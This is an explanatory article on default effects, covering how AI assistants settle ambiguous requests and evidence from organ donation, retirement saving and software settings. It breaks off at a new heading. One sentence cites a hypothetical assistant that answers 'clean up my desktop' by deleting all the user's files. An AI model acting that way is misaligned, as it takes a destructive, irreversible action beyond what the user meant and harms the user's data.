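# Default effects and AI assistants' readings of ambiguous requests

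## What is a default, and what is an assistant's default reading?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no active choice. A new phone rings with the tone its maker picked until the owner picks another, and a magazine subscription renews every year until the reader cancels it. Behavioural scientists have studied defaults for decades because people so often keep them, even when changing them would take a minute. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude create a less familiar kind of default. Many requests leave something open, and to answer them the assistant fills the gap with something the user did not choose.

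### Defaults, nudges and active choice

The default effect is the rise in an option's share of choices that comes from making it the default. Measuring it takes a comparison. Suppose an electricity company offers an ordinary tariff and a renewable one. If 40 customers in 100 pick the renewable tariff when the form preselects neither, and 65 end up with it when the form preselects it, the default effect is 25 percentage points. The 40 who wanted it anyway are no part of the effect. (The numbers are invented; real effects differ a good deal between organ donation, retirement saving and software.)

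Much research compares two opposite defaults, rather than comparing one default with no default. Under an opt-in rule, a person is out unless they act, and under an opt-out rule, a person is in unless they act. A shop uses opt-in if it sends its newsletter only to customers who tick a box, and opt-out if it sends it to everyone who doesn't untick the box. The gap in participation between the two rules will usually be wider than the gap between either rule and a form with no default, because the two rules pull in opposite directions.

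Defaults are part of choice architecture, the arrangement and presentation of options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A choice architect is anyone who arranges the options, such as a canteen manager who decides which dishes stand at the front of the counter. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Moving fruit to eye level is a nudge, but banning crisps or doubling their price is not. A default is a nudge only if people can opt out easily and cheaply, so the default in a subscription that can be cancelled only by registered letter is hardly a nudge.

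Active choice is an arrangement with no default, in which the person must choose before going on. For example, an airline's booking page may block payment until the traveller has clicked yes or no to a checked bag. This takes every traveller a moment, even those who do not care, and it works only for questions the designer thought to ask. Designers can often do without a default in this way, although defenders of nudging argue that some arrangement is unavoidable. Their example is the dishes on a counter, which do have to stand in some order.

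### One request, two emails

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant, "Write an email to my landlord about the heating." The tenant may want a friendly note asking for a repair, or a formal complaint claiming a rent reduction for the weeks without heat. The friendly note is less likely to start a dispute, but it doesn't ask for the rent reduction.

A request is ambiguous if it fits two or more readings that call for different responses, or if it leaves out a detail that matters. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. A query *q* is ambiguous if *A(q)*, the set of valid solutions consistent with it, has more than one member. The preference set *P* contains the specifications that, once added to the query, leave exactly one solution. Each specification must settle a separate point, and none may be superfluous. In the paper's example, a query depends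 on the "seniority" of staff, which could mean age, rank or date of joining, and one member of *P* specifies which. For the heating email, *P* might contain the purpose (repair or rent reduction) and a deadline for the landlord's reply.

Taken literally, the first part of this definition makes almost every writing task ambiguous, because no two drafts of an email are the same. Dutta and colleagues therefore add that when the possible readings are unlimited, *P* contains only what the user cares about, and any reasonable assumption will do for the rest. Most tenants, for example, will not mind whether the email opens with "Dear" or "Hello". *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a paper on factual questions, sets a similar limit. One of its prompts instructs a language model, the software on which an assistant runs, to ask the user only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers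 that the model can reliably provide. Under this rule, the model would not need to ask whether "the heating" means the boiler or the radiators if the same repair request covers both.

These definitions suit a user who has a meaning in mind but has failed to express it. Researchers often build that assumption into their tests. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a simulated user that is told it asked an ambiguous question and knows "exactly what you meant". A real tenant may just be cold and annoyed, and may not have thought about the rent at all, in which case the request has no correct reading for an assistant to recover.

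### Inference and default

An assistant infers a reading when the context favours that reading for this user. If the tenant said earlier that the flat had been without heat for three weeks, and asked how much rent a court might take off, the evidence supports the formal complaint. If the tenant mentioned that the landlord is an uncle who fixed the boiler within a day last winter, it supports the friendly note. Either inference may be wrong, but it rests on something about this person. Developers want assistants to look past the bare words of a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its assistant Claude should behave, contrasts helpfulness with "naive instruction-following" and ties helpfulness to people's deeper interests and intentions, which a nine-word request about heating does little to reveal.

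When neither the request nor its context decides between readings, the assistant can still act on one of them, which is its default reading. The same reply can be an inference from context in one conversation and a default reading in another, so a person shown only the reply could not tell which it was. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, contains an example. A user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. If the assistant's stored memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco team, OpenAI approves of an answer that directly lists that team's players. If the assistant has no such memory, OpenAI classes the same reply as a violation, with the comment "Guessing without any context".

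Readings based on facts about users in general are harder to classify. Suppose nine in ten tenants who type the heating request want a repair. That is a good reason to write the repair email if the assistant must write one, but it doesn't distinguish this tenant from the others. OpenAI instructs its models to assume, when instructions are ambiguous, that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being", but only as a default that must never override instructions. A reading chosen this way is better than a random one, but it is still a default reading because every tenant who supplies no context gets it, including the one in ten who wanted the complaint.

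Marketing research similarly distinguishes between mass defaults, which are the same for all customers, and personalised defaults, which a firm tailors to each customer using its records about them. The terms do not correspond exactly, because a personalised default is still a default, whereas a reading that the assistant infers from the tenant's own messages is not a default reading in the sense used here.

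Evidence also comes in degrees. A curt phrase in the request might slightly favour the complaint, and there is no exact point at which such hints stop counting. Even so, the distinction affects what a dissatisfied user can reasonably object to. A tenant who gave clear hints and got the wrong email can complain that the assistant inferred badly, while one who gave none can only question why the assistant defaults to that reading. A developer may have written a rule for that type of request, or the model may have come out of training with a habit that no one considered.

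### Four ways to respond

An assistant given the heating request and no helpful context can respond in four ways. The simplest is to act silently on one reading. The tenant then receives a polite repair request, ready to send, with no sign that another email was possible.

The assistant can also act and state its assumption. It writes the same repair request and adds that it assumed the purpose was a repair and can write a formal complaint instead. OpenAI prefers this response when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, a name shared by cities in New York and Minnesota. In the approved reply, the assistant lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites a correction. OpenAI considers it a violation if the assistant only asks which city the user means. The assistant can also state its assumption within the work itself. In another OpenAI example, a developer wants code translated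 into JavaScript, with only code in the reply. In the approved reply, the assistant assumes the code will run in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and says so in a comment on the first line.

An assistant that offers several versions writes both emails and labels them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) studies a form of this response in which a model pairs each possible interpretation with its own answer, and compares it with a procedure that asks the user a clarifying question. In tests that swapped the models used at different stages of the asking procedure, the quality of the interpretations mattered more than which model wrote the answers. The heating email illustrates a possible reason, since a tenant who wants to give notice and move out gains nothing from two well-written emails about repairs and rent.

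The remaining response is to ask a clarifying question about the request before answering it, such as whether the tenant wants a repair or money back. For the request "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband", OpenAI approves of a reply that asks about the tone and shared memories, and classes a generic card as a violation. Of the four responses, asking is closest to active choice, because the assistant doesn't write the email until the tenant replies. It differs from active choice in that the tenant can decline to choose. In experiments by Dutta and colleagues, the simulated user answers any question irrelevant to its preferences with "Please proceed with your best judgment", which leaves the decision to the assistant.

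A default reading determines the answer only when the assistant follows it silently or states it while answering. The other two responses, offering alternatives and asking a question, leave the choice to the user. They still involve choice architecture, because one email has to come first on the screen and a question that mentions repair and rent leaves out other purposes. OpenAI also allows combinations, such as a first draft with a question underneath. Without special instructions, the models that Dutta and colleagues tested mostly tried to answer right away.

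### Settings, rules and readings

A default reading is different from a default in the assistant's software, though the two are easy to confuse. A chat application may preselect one model for every new conversation and list the others in a menu. Like the ringtone, that model is an ordinary default, a named option that stays in force until the user changes it. A default reading applies only to a single request. No menu lists "friendly repair request" beside "formal complaint", and the tenant's next request will need its own reading.

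Settings can, however, affect what happens to readings. In an early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) described a setting named "interactive", which was on by default. With the setting on, the assistant would tend to be chatty and ask clarifying questions; with it off, the assistant would tend to give the requested content and little else. Only the company and developers building on its models could include the setting in their messages, so a default that the tenant could not change might have determined whether the tenant received a question or a finished email. The 2025 version describes a coding assistant with an "auto-apply code" option. When a user has selected that option and asks the assistant to repair a function, the changes appear directly in the user's files. The assistant's understanding of the repair is a reading, and the option is a setting that determines how far the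 assistant acts on that reading before anyone checks it.

OpenAI also uses the word for "default instructions", which are written rules that users or developers may override, some only by saying so and others through context alone. The advice to state assumptions in cases like Rochester is one of these rules. It can lead an assistant to a default reading, but it applies to a whole class of requests and anyone can look it up. Such a rule also doesn't record what assistants do, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target for model behaviour. The text also changes over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce a revision of 18 August 2026 and list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with smaller edits that are not itemised.

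### Does the name fit?

A silent default reading appears to meet the definition of a default. The tenant made no active choice between a repair request and a complaint, and the assistant acted on one of them. The tenant can also switch easily, since one more message will produce the other email.

The parallel is weaker when the person does nothing. An employee who ignores a pension form ends up in the employer's default plan, but the assistant's draft email requesting a repair reaches the landlord only if the tenant sends it. The parallel is closer when the assistant can act by itself, because its reading then takes effect without any further step from the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

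An employee can see from the box on a pension form that another answer exists, but a finished email doesn't show the user any other options. A default reading can still be a default in the behavioural scientists' sense, since a phone's factory ringtone is a default even if the owner doesn't know there are others. But the lack of visible options makes a default effect hard to recognise. If most tenants send the repair request as it stands, they may have wanted a repair from the start. To find a default effect, a researcher would have to compare them with similar tenants whose assistant had asked first, and see whether fewer of those chose the repair request.

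## How much do defaults change in organ donation, retirement saving and software?

The best-known comparison of opposite defaults concerns organ donation. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment, first published in 2003, in which 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. Some read that the default there was not to be an organ donor (opt-in), and others that it was to be one (opt-out). Both groups could confirm or change that status. The rest had no default and had to choose. Consent was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default.

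Almost all of the 40-point gap between the two rules comes from low consent under the opt-in rule. Under that rule, consent was 37 points lower than when people had to choose, although switching from the default took only a mouse click. About as many people agreed when donation was the default as when they had to choose, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The participants came from an online bulletin board, however, and their answers did not put anyone on a real register.

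### Who counts as a donor

The gap between opt-in and opt-out is far wider in real registers than in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment. For eleven European countries, they estimated the share of people who had opted in, or who had not opted out, depending on the law. In the four opt-in countries, the share was 4% in Denmark, 12% in Germany, 17% in the United Kingdom and 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries, it was 86% in Sweden and at least 98% in the other six. The Dutch share was low even though the government had posted over 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million. Johnson and Goldstein suggest that the gap is wider in real registers because leaving a real default involves forms, phone calls and letters.

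These percentages measure different things, since 28% of the Dutch had signed up while nearly all Austrians had merely not objected. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) uses a simple model from earlier work by Abadie and Gay that helps show who makes up the difference. Let *v* be how much a person prefers being a donor to not being one (negative for those who would rather not), and let *c* be the burden of declaring a preference. *F(x)* is the share of the population whose *v* lies below *x*. Under opt-in, only people with *v* above *c* register, so the consent rate is 1 − *F(c)*. Under opt-out, only people with *v* below −*c* refuse, so the rate is 1 − *F(−c)*. The gap is *F(c)* − *F(−c)*, the share of people whose preference, in either direction, is too weak for them to fill in a form.

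So the gap includes people mildly opposed to donation as well as people mildly in favour. Felder and Abbasi cite a German survey in which 17% of respondents wanted to be donors but had not formally said so. An opt-out rule would match these people's wishes better, but they are far too few to explain the difference between German and Austrian consent rates. Many of the extra Austrian "donors" are presumably undecided, would rather not donate, or have never thought about it.

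### From consent to organs

Consent to donate organs leads to a transplant only if the person dies with usable organs in a hospital equipped to recover them. In most countries the family also has a say. Johnson and Goldstein therefore looked at actual donors as well, using figures for 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, an increase of 16%. This was much smaller than the difference they found in registered consent, which was on average more than six times as high under opt-out.

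*Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) reviews a British experiment by Moseley and Stoker with about 4,000 adults. At the end of a survey, people who were not yet donors could visit the official registration site. Some had to tick a box to go there, and others had to untick one to avoid it. The pre-ticked box raised consent and visits by 53%, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed the registration form, which they still had to fill in themselves.

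Families matter because they have to interpret what the dead person did or failed to do. Under an opt-in rule, relatives can treat registration as a sign that the person wanted to donate. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England showing that, from 2010 to 2012, organs were 33 to 44 percentage points more likely to be recovered from medically suitable, brain-dead patients who had registered than from those who had not. Registration may not have caused the whole difference, because people who register may have relatives who favour donation anyway. Under an opt-out rule, relatives often cannot tell whether silence meant agreement. Steffel and colleagues report that family refusals rose after Chile adopted opt-out but did not change after Wales did.

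Opt-out laws also differ in how much they leave to relatives. In Austria, doctors recover organs without asking the family unless the deceased had objected, whereas many other countries with opt-out laws let relatives decide. Steffel and colleagues cite evidence that countries that legally require family consent have half the transplantation rates of countries that don't. Some of the apparent effect of defaults may therefore come from not consulting relatives.

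Active choice has done less well in practice than in the online experiment. In 2011 California replaced its opt-in organ donation question with one that asked people to answer yes or no. Steffel and colleagues report that consent fell by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to other states in the following months. People could leave the question unanswered, which kept them off the register, so the new form still had a default. Something similar happened in Virginia, where many residents gave no answer.

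Overall, Steffel and colleagues take a favourable view of opt-out. Across 14 studies that compared countries over several years, they estimate that donation rates were about 30% higher on average under opt-out, though individual estimates varied a great deal. In two studies, there was no visible difference in the share of potential donors who became actual donors, and in a third the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. In studies of countries before and after they changed the law, donations mostly rose, in some places very steeply, but many of these studies were small and few were adjusted for other changes happening at the same time.

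That second weakness is serious because countries that adopt opt-out often also reorganise their hospitals or train transplant coordinators, and donation has been growing in many places regardless of the law. Comparisons between countries have a related problem, because countries with different rules also differ in religion, wealth and medicine. The more recent studies try to address both problems by following countries that switched.

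### What happened when countries switched

In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) started with 39 countries that presume consent. Most had changed their laws before reliable records began, or had presumed consent in practice before the law changed, which left only Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. For these five, the researchers modelled the odds that a member of the population became a deceased donor in a given year. They allowed each country its own starting level and trend, and tested whether the odds shifted when the law changed.

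The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the default. At that pace, a country would have about 30% more donation after ten years without changing its law, so someone who simply compared one decade with the next could easily mistake growth with other causes for an effect of the default. Once the model accounted for this trend, the switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds. The uncertainty interval ran from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise, which excludes an increase as large as Johnson and Goldstein's 16%. Dallacker and colleagues also looked for a gradual acceleration after the switch and found none.

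This is good evidence against a large average effect in those five countries. But the model estimates a single effect of the law for all of them, so a poor result in one country can hide a real gain in another. It also has no comparison group of countries that kept opt-in. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by following 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six of which switched to opt-out while 18 kept opt-in. For each country that switched, the study compared the change in donor rates with the change over the same years in countries that did not. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that donor rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel if no law had changed.

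On average, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by a statistically significant 4.59 per million, or 29%. The estimates for each country, in donors per million people per year, were as follows.

| Country | Switch to opt-out | Change in deceased donors | Change in living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
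| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22 | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92 | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25 | −7.41 |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20 |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55 |

The non-significant average does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for deceased donors runs from a fall of 0.70 per million to a rise of 3.12 per million, which includes the rise of 2.3 that Johnson and Goldstein estimated in 2003. The average also combines very different results, with clear gains in deceased donors in Argentina and Wales and a clear loss in England.

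The three most recent switches happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Dallacker and colleagues associate with a drop of about 20% in the odds of donation in their five countries. Comparing England with countries that kept opt-in removes the pandemic's effect only if it disrupted transplants equally in both. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024), Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues avoided the pandemic by stopping at 2019. They used 33 countries, seven of which had switched, and found a significant rise of 2.79 deceased donors per million. Part of the disagreement about opt-out laws may therefore result from which countries and years researchers include.

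The fall in living donors is more consistent. It appears in all six countries in the table, although only the estimates for England, Scotland and the Netherlands are individually significant. The analysis that stopped at 2019 also found a significant fall, of 3.56 per million. In the later study, living and deceased donors combined fell by 3.38 per million, but the interval includes a small gain. Neither total directly measures lives saved, because a deceased donor typically supplies more than one usable kidney, while a kidney from a living donor tends to last longer and work better for the patient.

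Felder and Abbasi found a similar pattern in 26 countries between 2002 and 2022. Countries with opt-out laws had about 7 more transplants per million from deceased donors and about 7 fewer from living ones, so the totals were almost identical, at 62.4 per million in each group. They argue that relatives have less reason to donate a kidney if the patient is likely to get one from the waiting list. They estimate that opt-in countries' smaller supply of organs from deceased donors accounts for half of their higher rate of living donation. However, only the Netherlands changed its law in their data, and most Catholic countries have opt-out laws, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of religion.

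If deceased donation hardly rises after a switch, a better supply of organs cannot be the main reason why living donation falls. Güntürkün and colleagues propose that it falls because people believe the new law has solved the shortage. In their survey of 435 people, Austrians were more likely than Germans to think that supply met demand. They were also less willing to give an organ to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to close family. However, they also report that altruistic donations made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20, so a drop in altruistic donations alone could hardly produce a 29% fall.

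The size of the default effect in organ donation depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Opt-out raises registered consent by tens of percentage points. Its average effect on the number of deceased donors is small or uncertain, and its effect on the number of living and deceased donors combined could be negative.

### Enrolment and savings

Retirement saving offers better data on individuals, because employers keep monthly records of what each person does. Many US employers offer a 401(k), an account into which employees pay a percentage of their salary. Employers often add a matching contribution. Traditionally employees had to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up at a set rate, and they can change the rate or opt out.

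In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that had introduced automatic enrolment in its retirement savings plan. Participation among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a summary that Madrian co-wrote. At another employer that already enrolled people automatically, ending matching contributions had a much smaller effect, lowering participation by 8 percentage points.

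The default also affected how much people saved. One company enrolled new staff at 3% of salary and later raised the rate to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Among employees with 15 to 24 months at the company, 28% of those who started under the lower default were saving 3% and 24% were saving 6%. Under the higher default, 4% were saving 3% and 49% were saving 6%. A low default can therefore hold back people who would have saved more. Johnson and Goldstein note that the 3% default at the company Madrian and Shea studied reduced the number of employees who chose a higher rate.

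People opt out of a default if it suits them badly enough. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a retirement plan that put in 12% of an employee's income unless the employee chose otherwise. A year after joining the company, three quarters of employees had opted out of that rate.

The effect on participation also shrinks over time. At several large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by only 31 to 34 points after three years, because many employees who had to sign up eventually did. First-year participation rates miss these late starters, and they don't show what happens to the money when people change jobs.

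### From a percentage of pay to a pension

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure what remained after these later events. The researchers studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's savings rate every year, usually by 1% of income, until it reaches a ceiling or the employee opts out. Each firm applied its new policy only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after that date with about 56,000 who joined in the year before.

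For every employee they calculated a hypothetical balance, month by month, assuming a steady return of 5% a year so that luck in the stock market would not blur the comparison. In their notation, with the labels for individual employees left out, the balance at the end of month *t* is

*b*(*t*) = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*(*t* − 1) + *c*(*t*) × (1 + *m*(*t*) × *v*) / 12

Here *b* is the balance as a share of annual salary, *c* is the employee's contribution rate, *m* is the rate at which the employer matches it, and *v* is the share of the match that the employee keeps on leaving. Many firms require employees to stay for some years before they fully own the match, a rule known as vesting. The researchers then subtracted withdrawals and calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same final balance with no match and no withdrawals.

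Four of the nine firms introduced automatic enrolment alone. For these firms, Beshears and colleagues first extrapolate from one year of data, which suggests that automatic enrolment raises saving by 2.2% of income. The estimate falls to 1.8% with five years of records, because employees who had to sign up gradually catch up. It falls to 1.5% after subtracting employer contributions that people lose by leaving early, and to 0.6% after also subtracting withdrawals. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year, compared with $1,100 under the first estimate.

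Withdrawals make the largest difference. Employees who left a firm took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of moving it to another retirement account. Between 43% and 90% of new employees, depending on the firm, had left within five years. Automatic enrolment also creates many small balances. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque, unless the employee asked for something else.

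Automatic escalation had an even smaller effect. Choi and colleagues estimated it at 0.3% of income in the August 2024 version of their paper and revised this to 0.2% in the December version. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% of employees would accept escalation if it were the default, but at the five firms that used it, only 40% of employees still there on the first escalation date let their contribution rate rise. In a larger group of 21 plans, the figure was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Most of the increases would have happened anyway, because employees without automatic escalation also raised their rates over time.

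It is less clear how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs find the same kind of plan at their next employer and behave as they did before. Acceptance of escalation was higher at plans run by the investment company Vanguard, where about 63% of employees accepted it after one year. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the estimate for escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income, well above 0.2% but still far below what a simple reading of the first year would suggest.

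A smaller pension pot is not always a failure either, since someone between jobs may need the cash more than a slightly larger income at 70. Some of the extra saving may come from borrowing. In the United Kingdom, where small employers had to introduce automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates, Beshears and colleagues found that each month of exposure added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt such as credit cards. The same workers became less likely to default on loans and more likely to have a mortgage, so it is hard to tell from the pension account alone whether they were better off.

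### Settings that nobody changes

Software defaults take effect more directly than defaults in organ donation, where families may be consulted, or in retirement saving, where employees may leave their jobs. A word processor that saves documents automatically keeps doing so until someone turns the feature off. If people keep software defaults as often as they keep pension defaults, the person who chose them decides a good deal about how the program works.

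Designers often repeat a figure from *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011) by Jared Spool, an American usability researcher. Spool's team asked Microsoft Word users to send in the file that stored their settings, and several hundred did. According to Spool, fewer than 5% had changed any of the program's more than 150 settings. The rest had left automatic saving off, which was the default in that version. When the team interviewed some of them, they said they assumed Microsoft had a reason for switching it off.

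Spool asked contacts at Microsoft why. By his account, a programmer had temporarily filled the settings file with zeros, which meant "off", expecting someone to supply the proper defaults later, and nobody did. The story shows how a default may reflect no judgement even when users read one into it. However, it is second-hand, and Spool's survey is weak. His article gives no exact sample size and doesn't explain how he found his volunteers. People able to locate a settings file and email it were probably more confident with computers than most, which would make 5% too high for ordinary users, but no one can check this without the data.

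An older and more careful study found that customisation was much more common. In *User Customization of a Word Processor* (1996), Page, Johnsgard and colleagues followed 101 people as they used WordPerfect, then a rival to Word, for their everyday work. 92% had customised the program in some way, and heavy users customised it more. The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Customising included small conveniences, such as adding a button to a toolbar, and someone who does that may never open the menu that controls automatic saving. Still, the WordPerfect study makes it hard to argue that people never change their settings. They seem more likely to change the ones they can see and have a use for.

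### Google, Bing and a preselected model

Search engines provide stronger evidence, because researchers can vary the default and observe what people use. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (latest version January 2026), reports a field experiment with American desktop users. The researchers required some Google users to make an active choice between search engines, which raised Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. This suggests that most Google users would choose Google if they had to pick, and that the effort of changing a setting keeps very few of them from using Bing.

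The researchers also changed the default from Google to Bing for another group of Google users, and many of them kept Bing even though they were free to change back. Another group accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, and about a third preferred to keep it afterwards, after their opinion of its results improved. So a regulator who tested only a choice screen would conclude that the default hardly matters, while one who tested a switch to Bing would conclude that it matters a lot.

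The size of a default effect depends on what the default is compared with, even for the same people and the same options. Google users who had to choose a search engine already knew Google, and their choices reflected years of using it as well as their beliefs about Bing. Those who were switched to Bing had a new product in front of them and a reason to do nothing. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, too, active choice gave almost the same result as one of the two defaults and a very different result from the other.

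The preselected model in a chatbot, described in the previous section, is a similar setting. ChatGPT users mostly had to choose a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, until OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning without being asked. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reported that after the release the share of people using reasoning models on a typical day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

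These numbers fit the idea that few people change the preselected model, but they count daily use, not how many users had ever opened the menu. OpenAI also limited how often people could use its reasoning models, and many simple requests don't need one. Some of the increase may have come from curiosity about a new release. Most importantly, the figures don't measure whether people got better answers.

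## Why do people stay with defaults?

Most of the employees and software users described so far could have left their default with a phone call, a form or a few clicks. A simple rule describes when people do so. Let *u(d)* be the value to a person of the default *d*, and *u(best)* the value of the option that suits them best. The person keeps the default when

*u(best)* − *u(d)* < *c*

where *c* is the opt-out cost, meaning what it appears to cost the person to leave. An employee who would gain $50 from a different savings rate, but would pay $60 to avoid the paperwork, stays put.

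Researchers cannot observe the switching cost *c* directly, so they infer it from what people give up by staying, and the estimate is sometimes implausibly high. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani's *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (2018) cites an estimate for a worker who earns $40,000 and whose employer adds 50 cents to every dollar saved. By staying at a default contribution of zero, this worker loses $1,200 in matching money. Hardly anyone would pay $1,200 to avoid calling the human resources department, so the inferred cost must include something besides the call. The main candidate explanations are effort, implied endorsement, reference points and inattention.

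### Effort

People can avoid effort by staying with a default. Leaving it can take physical effort, such as finding and posting a form, and mental effort, because they first have to work out what they want. Physical effort alone cannot explain the 40-point gap in Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment on organ donation, because switching took one click. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, adds that ignorance cannot explain the gap either, because every participant read the policy immediately before deciding.

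Mental effort is harder to rule out. Blumenstock and colleagues studied it with Roshan, then Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which offered its staff a new savings account. The researchers randomly assigned each of 949 employees a default contribution of 0% or 5% of salary and a matching contribution of 0%, 25% or 50%. Employees could pick any rate up to 10% and change it by telling human resources in person or by phone, email or text message. After two months, 28% of those who started at 0% were contributing, compared with 68% of those who started at 5%. The default raised participation about as much as a 50% match did.

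Later in the trial, the researchers offered a financial consultation to some employees, chosen at random. Help with calculating how much money they would have at different savings rates was the part most closely associated with switching. Of the 469 employees in this group, 54 (11.5%) changed their rate on the day of the consultation or the day after, when almost no one else was switching. This suggests that some employees had stayed because they found it hard to work out a good rate. However, the consultation also gave them a convenient opportunity to switch, and nearly nine in ten still kept their existing rate.

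Even a moderate effort can keep people at a default for a long time if they can put it off. Blumenstock and colleagues model this as present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Let *v* be the total reward from switching, which arrives later, and *k* the effort of switching. A present-biased person multiplies everything in the future by a number *β* below 1. Switching today is worth *βv* − *k*, but switching later is worth more, *βv* − *βk*, because the effort is then also in the future.

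As an invented example, suppose that the effort of switching (*k*) is 10, the weight given to future rewards and efforts (*β*) is 0.7, and the reward is 4 for each of the six months left in a savings scheme. Switching now is worth 0.7 × 24 − 10 = 6.8. Switching next month, when five months of reward remain, is worth 0.7 × (20 − 10) = 7, so the employee decides to wait. The employee makes the same choice each month until too few months are left for switching to seem worthwhile, and has then lost a reward of 24 to avoid an effort of 10. Someone with a *β* of 1 would have switched on the first day. In the Afghan trial, employees who showed present bias in separate tests were significantly more likely to keep their default.

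If people keep defaults to save mental effort, they should keep them more often when they have little time to think. The evidence is mixed. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, timed people as they chose between two types of light bulb. The faster half averaged 23 seconds and kept the default 57% of the time. The slower half averaged 64 seconds and kept it 62% of the time. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

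White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, object that even the faster group had plenty of time. In their own experiments, people decided whether to donate to a charity or similar organisation, sometimes with only two seconds to answer. Making donation the default increased donations when people decided quickly, but had little or no effect when they took longer. This was true even of participants who did not know their time was limited.

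A two-second limit may leave people unable to switch, which is different from choosing not to make the effort. A shortage of time also doesn't easily explain why many employees keep their default retirement contribution, because they have months to change it, though they may spend very little of that time thinking about it. If they stay with the default to avoid mental effort, help with the calculation should weaken the default effect more than a simpler form would.

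### Implied endorsement

A new employee who does not know how much to save may assume that the employer does. If the default is 3%, the employee may infer that whoever set it considers 3% suitable for most staff, and so view that rate more favorably. Following the default can be a sensible way to use the employer's knowledge if the employer is well informed and has the employee's interests in mind. It works badly if no one gave the default any thought, as in Spool's story about Microsoft Word.

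McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments about organ donation and retirement saving. They conclude that default effects arise partly because policymakers can reveal their attitudes through the default they choose. People who distrust whoever set the default should then be less inclined to follow it. For example, a traveller who suspects that an airline preselected insurance for its own profit has a reason to untick the box. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* summarises research finding that default effects shrink when people distrust the source, and might even reverse. White and colleagues list a study in which sceptical consumers tended to go against the default settings they were offered for products such as computers and holiday packages.

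Employees in the Afghan trial had no reason to read their starting rate as a recommendation, because human resources staff told them all that chance would determine both that rate and their match. Staff also described the account to everyone as a new benefit, so any endorsement of saving applied equally to both groups. Employees did not seem to treat 5% as advice. Only 6 of 472 actively chose that rate, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. When the researchers asked 428 employees why they had or had not changed their rate, none mentioned the employer.

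Implied endorsement therefore contributed little or nothing to the 40-point default effect. However, at the end of the trial only 75% of employees said they believed the matches were random, while the rest disagreed or were unsure. Endorsement may still matter when an employer chooses a default deliberately, and the effect might then have been larger. Where people mistake defaults for advice, Dinner and colleagues suggest telling them plainly that the default is not a recommendation.

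### Reference points

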